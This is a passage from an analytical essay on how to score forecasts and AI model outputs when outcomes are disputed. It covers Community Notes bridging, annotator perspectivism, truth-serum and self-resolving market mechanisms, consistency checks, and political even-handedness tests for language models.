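Bridging gives each camp a veto. In the worked example, four people could keep Note A hidden by voting against it or by doing nothing, whether or not it was true. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a community note that corrected an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and was rated Helpful in about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its Helpful status within about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters may have contributed.

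X's main defence is to ignore unreliable raters. In the 2022 version, the algorithm reached a provisional verdict on each note, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time. This makes crude sabotage harder, but it also removes honest people who often disagree with the consensus. Bertani and colleagues explain that new volunteers still have to match the consensus often enough before they can write notes. Like UMA's penalty, this rewards people for predicting the verdict.

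A more basic reply is that a veto can only keep true statements out of the answer key, while a biased judge can add false ones, which for many purposes do more harm. But missing answers can still distort scores if one camp uses its veto more than the other. Suppose two parties, Red and Blue, each win 50 of 100 elections. Blue's supporters accept all their defeats, while Red's accept only 10 of theirs. The answer key then contains 50 Red victories and 10 Blue ones, all correct. On this key, a forecaster who always gives Red an 83% chance gets a Brier score of 0.14, beating one who always says 50% and scores 0.25. On all 100 elections, the first forecaster would score 0.36 and lose to the second.

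It is hard to tell from the verdicts alone whether this is happening. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning Americans had received a Helpful note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning Americans. Right-leaning users may have posted more falsehoods, or right-leaning raters may have been more willing to accept corrections of their own side. Left-leaning users may also have deleted more of their corrected posts, and the study could not count deleted posts.

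### Agreeing on a mistake

Opponents can also agree on something false, because bridging removes errors that follow party lines but not errors the parties share. Suppose a judge from each camp is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and are wrong on about 6% of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are still wrong on 20% of them.

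Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the published notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Agreement between the camps did not come at the expense of accuracy in this case, even though American politics was bitterly divided over vaccines. However, the researchers could check those notes against medical evidence, and the notes that reached Helpful status may have been the ones for which that evidence was clearest.

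Foreign affairs may be riskier, because both of a country's main parties can rely on the same government sources. In early 2003, many Democrats and Republicans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A panel balanced between the two parties might well have recorded that as true in the answer key. Adding judges from countries that opposed the war would have made agreement harder, and the delay would have been useful.

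## Scoring against every judge's answer

An evaluator can keep every judge's answer and score models against all of them. Bridging, by contrast, leaves a question out of the answer key when the camps disagree about it, and a balanced average reduces their disagreement to one number. Scoring against every answer is called perspectivism, and it comes from natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle text. Researchers in that field hire people, called annotators, to label examples for training or testing a model, such as by deciding whether a comment is toxic or a reply is ironic. Annotators often disagree, and no later event shows who was right.

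### The case against a majority label

The usual practice is to keep the majority's label and discard the rest. Aroyo and Welty were early to challenge it, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). According to Xu and Jurgens's survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), they questioned whether a unique truth lies behind crowdsourced labels. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. One of Plank's examples is a person who hears "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent". One reader could take the reply as a yes and another as a no without either making a mistake.

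A majority label discards information. A 51 to 49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so a model trained on the labels cannot learn which cases were close. Majority labels can also erase a minority's consistent view. If 30% of annotators belong to a group that recognises a certain slur and the other 70% have never heard it, the group will be outvoted on every comment that contains the slur.

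Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, add that a model trained this way presents the majority's opinion as seemingly objective advice. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a toxicity classifier that looked much better than it was when scored against majority labels. It scored 0.95 against those labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 once the evaluation properly counted annotators outside the majority.

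### Estimating who is right

An older method treats disagreement as error. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. It assumes that every item *i* has one hidden true label, and that annotator *j* has error rates *a*ⱼ. Given the labels *y*ᵢⱼ that the annotators chose, the method looks for the error rates that make those labels most likely. If the items are yes-or-no questions and a share *π* of them are truly yes, it maximises the following product, in which each bracket covers both possible true labels of one item:

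$$L = \prod_i \Big[\pi \prod_j P(y_{ij}\mid \text{yes}, a_j) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P(y_{ij}\mid \text{no}, a_j)\Big].$$

A program can start from the majority labels and count how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recomputes the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time answer "yes", and a third who is right 95% of the time answers "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the weight for "yes" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018, and the weight for "no" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability that "no" is correct is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%, although a majority voted "yes".

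The method works well when a few experts know more than everyone else, but it can fail badly when annotators divide into camps. Suppose 60 annotators vote as one block and 40 as another, and the blocks differ on half the items, spread evenly over yes and no answers. Starting from the majority labels, the program estimates that the 60 are never wrong and that the 40 do no better than chance. It then gives the 40 no weight on any item, even if they were right every time, because the labels are its only evidence. The formula also treats annotators' errors as independent, so 60 people who repeat the same news report count as 60 independent sources. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer variant, NUTMEG, that estimates reliability within each demographic group and infers a separate label for each group.

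### Keeping the disagreement

Basile and colleagues distinguish two versions of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many annotators' labels but still combine them into one, perhaps with a method like Dawid and Skene's. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training or testing.

The simplest way to score against every judge's answer is with a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give the example of a person who walks into a room, hears Steve say "hi!" and replies "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, and chose 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is 50% for a rating of 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

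Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that training on soft labels takes only a one-line change to the usual training formula. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) compared this with training on majority labels for hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance, which is whether a text supports or opposes something. The models trained on soft labels matched the annotators' distributions more closely and classified texts better. They were less confident about irony and stance, which seems appropriate for texts that readers disagree about.

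A soft label does not show who gave which answer. A 60–40 split looks the same whether each party divides 60 to 40 or the parties oppose each other almost completely. A model can keep that information by predicting each annotator's answers separately. In one design, a shared network processes the text, and a small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. This becomes impractical with thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items, so newer designs give each annotator a set of coordinates, much as Community Notes gives raters a position on an axis. No design can predict annotators perfectly, because people are inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

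Jury learning builds on these individual predictions and lets the model's user choose whose judgements count. Gordon and colleagues used a set of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The user fills 12 jury seats by describing the jurors, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The program picks annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment they haven't seen, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries' verdicts differed. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the verdict.

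The predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same rating. The average error was 0.81 for a version that used only the annotators' group memberships, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Among the racial groups tested, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

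Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These reversed the standard classifier's verdict on about 14% of comments. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, which may explain many of the reversals. But the juries also used a different model from the standard classifier, and the study did not separate the two effects. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose verdicts were reversed, compared with 37% of the time about the others.

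### One joke, several scores

Suppose ten annotators decide whether a joke is offensive. All five on the left and one of the five on the right say yes, so the split is 60 to 40. One model gives a 95% chance of yes for every annotator, and another gives 60% for every annotator. A third predicts yes for each left-wing annotator and no for each right-wing one, or 50% yes overall.

An evaluator could score the models against the majority label (yes), the soft label (60% yes), or each group's own majority label (yes for the left and no for the right). The Brier score works for the majority and group labels. For the soft label, the evaluator can use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. The first model predicted 95% yes, so its distance is |0.95 − 0.6| + |0.05 − 0.4| = 0.70. The evaluator can also count how many individual annotators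 the model gets wrong. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Prediction | Brier score, majority label | Manhattan distance, soft label | Average Brier score, group labels | Annotators predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% yes for everyone | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 4 of 10 |
| 60% yes for everyone | 0.16 | 0 | 0.26 | 4 of 10 |
| Yes for the left, no for the right | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

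Each model comes first under one of the three answer keys, and rankings in real tests can change in the same way.

Cross-entropy is another common measure for soft labels. For a prediction *r* on this joke, it equals −0.6 ln *r* − 0.4 ln(1 − *r*). A prediction of 60% gets the best possible score, which is 0.67 rather than zero, and a model that is 100% certain of the majority's answer gets an infinite penalty. Leonardelli and colleagues stopped using cross-entropy after earlier research found that it had several counterintuitive properties.

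An evaluator could also compute a Brier score against each annotator's answer and average the ten results. A model that reports *r* for everyone then scores

$$0.6(1-r)^2 + 0.4r^2 = (r-0.6)^2 + 0.24.$$

This is the same formula as for a forecaster's expected score, with the share of judges who say yes in place of the probability of a yes, so the best report is 0.6. Scoring against every judge's answer therefore rewards a model for predicting how the judges will split.

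### How well models predict annotators

Leonardelli and colleagues ran the third Learning With Disagreements competition, LeWiDi-2025, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The competition had four datasets and two tasks: predicting each item's soft label and predicting each annotator's own label. The table gives the average error on the second task. For irony and inference (whether one statement follows from another), the error is the share of wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators rated on a numerical scale, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale's length.

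| Dataset | Annotators | Best system | Always guessing the commonest label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| Irony, nine languages | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

The irony result is the least impressive, since the best system beat simply predicting the most common label by less than three percentage points. The large gains came on datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything and explained their choices in writing. The best systems used those explanations, which can reveal the label, so these gains may be weak evidence of how well systems can predict the labels of people who don't explain their choices.

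On soft labels for irony, the winning system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution. With only two possible answers, it missed the share of annotators who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average. Part of that error comes from having only about five annotators per item. If a population divides 60 to 40, samples of five will miss the true share by about 17 points on average, so even a model that predicted the population's split exactly would show an error of that size.

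The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined those predictions into soft labels. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while demographic details such as age and gender added almost nothing.

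Every annotator in the LeWiDi tests had also appeared in the training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test by separating the annotators whose labels train a model from the users whose judgements it must predict. Some versions of the test give the model a few of each user's own labels, and others give it only personal details. Besides an overall score, the test reports averages by user, by text and by trait, which can reveal that a model predicts the judgements of one age group or nationality less well than those of others.

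Lo and colleagues tested the framework on five datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the ironic or hateful texts with fewer false alarms. On texts outside the training data, adding personal details made little difference, with the score going from 0.555 to 0.542 for irony and from 0.688 to 0.691 for hate speech. The details helped more with the safety of chatbot conversations, where the score rose from 0.34 to 0.40. These results, like the winning team's, suggest that a person's demographic group is a poor substitute for the person's own answer.

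### From jokes to elections

When people split 60 to 40 over whether a joke is offensive, the split may be the answer, since there may be nothing about the joke that would prove the minority wrong. But if they disagree over who received more votes in an election, one side is mistaken, and the split only measures what people believe about the result.

Many perspectivists accept this limit. Lo and colleagues state that PersEval does not cover tasks with a single correct answer. Sirotkina recommends reliability estimates such as Dawid and Skene's for factual matters like whether a bill has passed, and warns that strong perspectivism could treat noise on such matters as a point of view. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates questions with several valid answers from factual disagreements, which can come from misinformed annotators.

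Agreement among annotators is the wrong test for telling the two kinds of question apart when an outcome is contested. Plank accepts a single label for "What is the capital of Italy?" because annotators largely agree on the answer, but if half of them had learned at school that the capital was Milan, it would still be Rome. Basile and colleagues also use agreement to place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective. They extend perspectivism to medical diagnosis partly because doctors often disagree, citing a kappa of just 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Under a test based on agreement, the Venezuelan election would be classed as subjective only because the government disputed the count.

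In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct every ground truth, even one based on measurements. One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars that counts a crater as fresh only if there are images from before and after the impact, so it probably excludes some recent craters that lack an earlier photograph. The creators of another dataset put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class and did not record which ones they were. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results.

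Somebody does have to choose the categories and the evidence, and different choices produce different answer keys. But this does not make the facts depend on the annotator. For example, a mushroom of unknown edibility still either poisons people or does not, and a third category for such mushrooms would have recorded only that their edibility was unknown.

In the prediction-market dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, a soft label from ordinary English speakers would have been more informative than the token holders' single verdict. A soft label also suits the question of whether an election was "free and fair", provided that people agree on the facts, but not the question of who received more votes. Real questions often involve both facts and judgment, and Sirotkina describes the boundary between resolvable and irreducible disagreement as a continuum. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy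 Annotation* (2026) studies a case where grading answers takes factual knowledge but annotators' social backgrounds also matter.

Scoring forecasts on a factual question against every judge's answer can reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose 60% of judges believe that González won the Venezuelan election and 40% believe that Maduro did. A forecaster who gave González a 95% chance would get an average Brier score of (0.95 − 0.6)² + 0.24, or about 0.36. One who gave him 60% would get a better score of 0.24, even if González had certainly received more votes. The 60/40 split, used as a soft label, is also easy to misread as a probability. An impartial evaluator should not necessarily be 60% confident in an answer just because 60 people are certain of it and 40 are certain of the other.

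Jury learning has a similar problem. Gordon and colleagues list misinformation as a task on which social groups may disagree irreconcilably. A community can reasonably choose whose standards of politeness its moderators enforce. If its members could choose a jury for election claims in the same way, each party could pick jurors who believe that it won.

A perspectivist can reply that an answer key should record what each group believes, label it as belief, and treat the factual question separately. For Venezuela, the key could include one question about who received more votes according to the published tally sheets, and another, answered by a survey, about what share of Maduro's supporters believe he received more. Both questions have definite answers, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. This is similar to the earlier suggestion to ask both what INDEC will report and what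 an independent price index will show.

The reply answers the objection about jokes and elections, because it would let a model learn that a false belief is common without learning that the belief is 40% likely to be true. The beliefs are also worth forecasting for their own sake, since whether a losing candidate's supporters accept the result can affect what they do next. But an evaluator still needs a named source, a vote, an expert or a bridging rule to fill in the factual entry, and each of these has weaknesses. The belief entry could also be wrong, since people may not tell a survey what they really believe.

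### Who belongs in the pool

A soft label depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 90% of opposition supporters and 10% of government supporters believe that González won. A pool with equal numbers from each side gives a soft label of 50%, while a pool with 70% opposition supporters gives 66%, although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluator would also have to decide whether to include emigrants, most of whom could not vote, or foreigners who had followed the election closely. Reporting each group separately avoids having to weight the groups, but the evaluator still has to choose which groups to report.

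Even a large pool can be unrepresentative. In Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data, on average, 74% of a comment's annotators were White. Some people's views may also not belong in the pool. Lo and colleagues give the example of white supremacists, whose opinions about hate speech could be worth studying but whose labels would produce a harmful model. Excluding them is reasonable for a moderation tool, but an evaluator who excludes a political camp from a record of what people believe makes that record false.

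A good pool also takes a lot of time. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no task. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes to settle a forecasting question, so 12 people working at that speed would spend about 3,900 hours between them on the company's 1,499 questions. An evaluator would probably use a pool only for the few questions that people dispute.

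An organised minority could distort the answers if the pool accepts volunteers. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators say that an event happened, and then 25 activists join and all say that it did not. The majority label stays the same, but the soft label falls from 95% to 76%, which makes a settled fact look controversial. It would take more than 90 activists to change the majority label, while each one who joins shifts the soft label.

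Filtering out unreliable annotators is a poor defence because, as with Community Notes, it also removes honest people who often disagree with the majority. In a paper for *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025), Fleisig and colleagues found that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels, which perspectivism is supposed to preserve.

Separate labels for each group limit the damage to the groups that the activists join, but small groups are easy to take over. The test data for jury learning included 11,262 annotators, of whom 54 were Hispanic conservative men. Annotators described their own identities, so 55 newcomers claiming to be Hispanic conservative men would have become the group's majority. An evaluator can make such a takeover much harder by drawing the pool at random from a known population, as a pollster does, and by fixing its membership before anyone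 knows which questions will be contested.

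## Grading without an outcome, or not grading at all

Even a randomly drawn panel reports only what its members believe. An evaluator who distrusts every available judge may prefer to leave a contested question ungraded, because dropping one question from a test of 200 makes the average a little noisier, while grading it with a wrong answer gives the best score on that question to whoever made the same mistake as the judge.

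The evaluator can still try to learn something from the disputed questions by using methods that don't require knowing who won. Economists have designed ways to reward honest reports by comparing different people's reports, and AI researchers test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other or treat both political sides alike.

### Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed asking respondents for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A respondent who chooses answer *k* scores

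$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here *x̄* is the share of people who chose an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is the respondent's own prediction. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and *α* sets its weight.

Suppose 100 people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, an example Prelec used in later work. (The capital is Harrisburg.) The 60 who answer yes think it is obvious and predict that 80% will agree. The 40 who answer no know that the mistake is common and predict 60% yes. With *α* = 1, the scores are:

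| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| No | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 |

The correct answer earns more, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

The rule encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no expects "no" to be more common than the average respondent predicts, and so expects it to earn a bonus. Prelec proved that honesty is each respondent's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof requires many respondents with a common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that Frank and colleagues found the method made people more honest in online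 surveys.

Political camps often lack a common prior. Suppose the 60 are Venezuelan opposition supporters who answer that González received more votes, and they expect 80% agreement because everyone they talk to agrees. The 40 are government supporters who answer Maduro, but they know that online panels lean towards the opposition and predict 60% for González. Maduro gets the bonus, by the same margin as "no" did in the Pennsylvania example. The calculation can therefore give the same result whether the minority is better informed about the vote or just aware that it is outnumbered.

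This is a problem only if an evaluator treats the surprisingly common answer as the true one. Prelec designed the score to reward honest answers, and it could still be useful for surveys of what each camp believes.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger and colleagues wanted forecasts on questions that no event will settle, such as how many lives a mask mandate would save. Their method, reciprocal scoring, divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

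One worry is that people could agree on any number. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Their answers would match if all three said zero without thinking, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is their best answer. The method therefore needs some forecasters who act in good faith. It also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is unbiased, so that errors cancel out across the group.

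The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that did have outcomes, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, whose prizes depended on Brier scores, on closeness to a panel of proven forecasters (reciprocal scoring), or on chance. On the main measure, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. Reciprocal scoring therefore motivated people about as well as scoring against real outcomes, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used their full range of estimates. None of the questions had an outcome that people would have disputed along party lines.

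A shared bias is harder to deal with. In the paper's model, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize for matching others. If the prize matters *π* times as much as the truth, a forecaster who believes the true value is *θ* and expects the others to average *m* does best by reporting

$$f = \frac{\theta + \pi m}{1+\pi}.$$

Suppose she thinks Maduro received 30% of the vote but expects the other group to trust the electoral council and answer 50%. With *π* = 3, she reports 45%, and a larger prize would move her closer to their mistaken answer. If she also trusts the council, both groups report 50% and everyone gets an excellent score.

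Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong track records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is reasonable for questions about pandemic deaths, but a record built on uncontested questions is weak evidence about how someone will judge a disputed election. Putting opposing parties in the two groups wouldn't help, because each group would be scored on how well it predicted the other's beliefs.

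Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy measures. That seems the right role for them here too.

### Markets that pay on a later report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last trader's forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. Everyone except the last few traders then receives a payment based on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, as measured against the final one. If the previous forecast was *v*, the trader reports *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

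$$r\ln\frac{q}{v} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-v}.$$

A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.25 if the final forecast is 90% and loses 0.26 if it is 30%. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing, which removes one easy way to collect money without contributing information. The last few traders get a flat fee because they would otherwise have too much influence over the forecast that determines their payment.

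The last trader's report can stand in for the truth because that trader has seen the most information. This requires traders to share a common prior and each to have some informative evidence. Each trader's evidence must also be independent of the others' evidence, conditional on the truth. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium if enough others trade between each trader and the last one.

Independence is the assumption that partisan news is most likely to violate. Suppose ten traders report, one after another, that they have 70% reliable evidence that Maduro won. If the evidence is independent and both candidates were equally likely at the start, the odds that he won rise to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. But if all ten watched the same broadcast, they share one piece of evidence, and the odds should be only 7 to 3. A final trader who doesn't realise this will be almost certain that Maduro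 won, and the market will pay the earlier traders for moving the forecast in that direction.

Different priors cause another problem. If half the traders will put González at 95% whatever they see, and the other half at 10%, the expected final forecast is 52.5%. Someone who is sure that González won should then report close to 52.5%, because the payment depends on the last trader's forecast.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, comparing it to a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled markets on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The prices had correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the actual results, so their accuracy doesn't show how people trade when they know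 that no result will come. Random closing and flat fees, which Srinivasan and colleagues use, address some incentive problems but cannot supply the independent evidence that the researchers' proof assumes.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

An evaluator can also check whether a single model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives both major parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, someone could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test with ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability of *P* times the probability of *Q* if *P* happens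 must equal the probability of both.

They score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting it. For an event with probability *p* whose opposite receives probability *n*, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right).$$

This is zero when *p* and *n* add up to one. Two forecasts of 60% give about 0.04, four times the researchers' threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 58% of pairs built from questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

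Consistency can be measured immediately, which makes it attractive for grading forecasts of distant events. The researchers built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028. On questions with known answers, more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlations were stronger, at 0.92 and 0.71. Part of this is presumably because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

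When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profits, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of good forecasting among models not trained for it, but training a model to be consistent is a poor way to improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

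### Mirror-image prompts

AI companies mostly use another kind of consistency test, which compares how a model treats opposing political sides. The two voter-ID prompts in NewsBench are a small example. A larger one, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, published in November 2025, covers 150 American topics, each with a pair of prompts that ask for the same kind of help with opposing positions, such as an essay, an analysis or a joke. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether one response is better or both are "similarly helpful". A pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The test separately records refusals and how much each response acknowledges counterarguments.

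According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic used Claude to grade both Claude and its competitors, but it also published the prompts and tried other judges. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts 92% of the time. Because most pairs pass, two judges would agree on about 82% of them by chance, so the kappa was only 0.55.

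Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements between judges. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response did what the user asked and the other only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair because of that difference. The judges applied different ideas of fairness, so the choice of judge affects the grade even when there is no outcome to decide. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

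A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test with about 500 prompts, which ask about each of 100 topics in five ways, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each response separately for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly charged liberal prompts increased bias in its models' responses the most. The test excluded web search, which is a significant gap for contested outcomes because a model usually has to search to find out what happened in a recent election, and political bias could affect which sources it relies on.

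Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, went further and trained a model to be consistent. They started with 50 pairs of politically matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked a model to argue for and against each. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it produced a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise specific doctrines and movements instead. Either response might be defensible alone, but together they hold the two religions to different standards.

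The paper uses two scores because each is easy to game alone. Sentiment Consistency measures whether a model describes both sides in the same tone and with the same scrutiny, but a model can do well by hedging about everything. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the responses do what the user asked, and a model can do well by agreeing with every prompt. Despite its name, this second score averages the helpfulness of individual responses and does not compare the two sides.

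Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses reinforcement learning with roughly 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, the researchers generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning response on each topic, and an AI judge places the model's response on a five-point scale between them. A response at the midpoint gets the highest reward. The researchers multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive response gets a low reward even at the midpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses during training, and GPT-5.5 judged the final test.

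| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

A small model beat much larger ones, though it had the advantage of training on the criteria the test uses. Its score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompts, so it learned more than the format of the researchers' prompts.

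The main weakness is the definition of balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the two reference responses are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided midpoint. A well-chosen midpoint may reasonably describe both sides of a policy dispute such as gun control, but on a question of fact it could be halfway between a true statement and a false one. The researchers intend the method for framing and say it leaves consensus positions alone, but there is no consensus position on a contested outcome.

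### How a model can pass every test and be wrong

A model whose forecasts follow whatever an electoral authority declares might give a 95% probability that Maduro received the most votes in 2024 and 5% that González did. These probabilities add up to one, and the model's other forecasts can be consistent with them, such as a high probability that the opposition's tally sheets are forgeries. The model would then pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules, but if González received more votes, its Brier score on the question would be 0.90.

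The same model can write equally persuasive essays for both candidates, with the same tone and number of caveats, and pass the mirror-image tests too. A more accurate model could do worse, because an honest pair of essays will be unequal if it has real tally sheets to cite for González and only unsupported totals for Maduro. The easiest way to make the essays equal is to weaken the argument for González or invent evidence for Maduro. Anthropic's criteria include accuracy for some kinds of response, but its judge would need the facts to detect invented evidence.

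Philip Tetlock and David Rozado try to avoid this by testing standards of evidence instead of final positions. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* describes their "turnabout tests", in which a model evaluates the same evidence twice with only the political labels changed. In tests of thirty models, changing the politics of the person behind a proof, a piece of code or a CV affected evaluations only slightly on average, and less in more capable models. Changing the politics of the evidence itself, such as whether a policy's results favoured the left or the right, produced a larger lean to the left that was no smaller in more capable models.

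Turnabout tests are fairer to an accurate model, because they let it treat the candidates differently when their evidence differs. But the model that follows every electoral authority would also pass, because it would follow the Venezuelan council just as closely if the opposition controlled it. Its standard is impartial but bad, and evaluators need at least some elections where they know who won to find that out. Rozado and Tetlock's wider framework also measures factual recall and forecast accuracy, which both require an answer key.

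### Leaving contested questions out

Annulling a question is simpler than any of these tests, and no forecaster loses points for disagreeing with a bad judge. But forecasters can anticipate which questions will be annulled, and this changes what the score rewards.

Let *p* be the forecaster's probability of a yes. Let *s*₁ be the chance that the question survives if the answer is yes, and *s*₀ the chance that it survives if the answer is no. Only surviving questions count, so the best report is

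$$q = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

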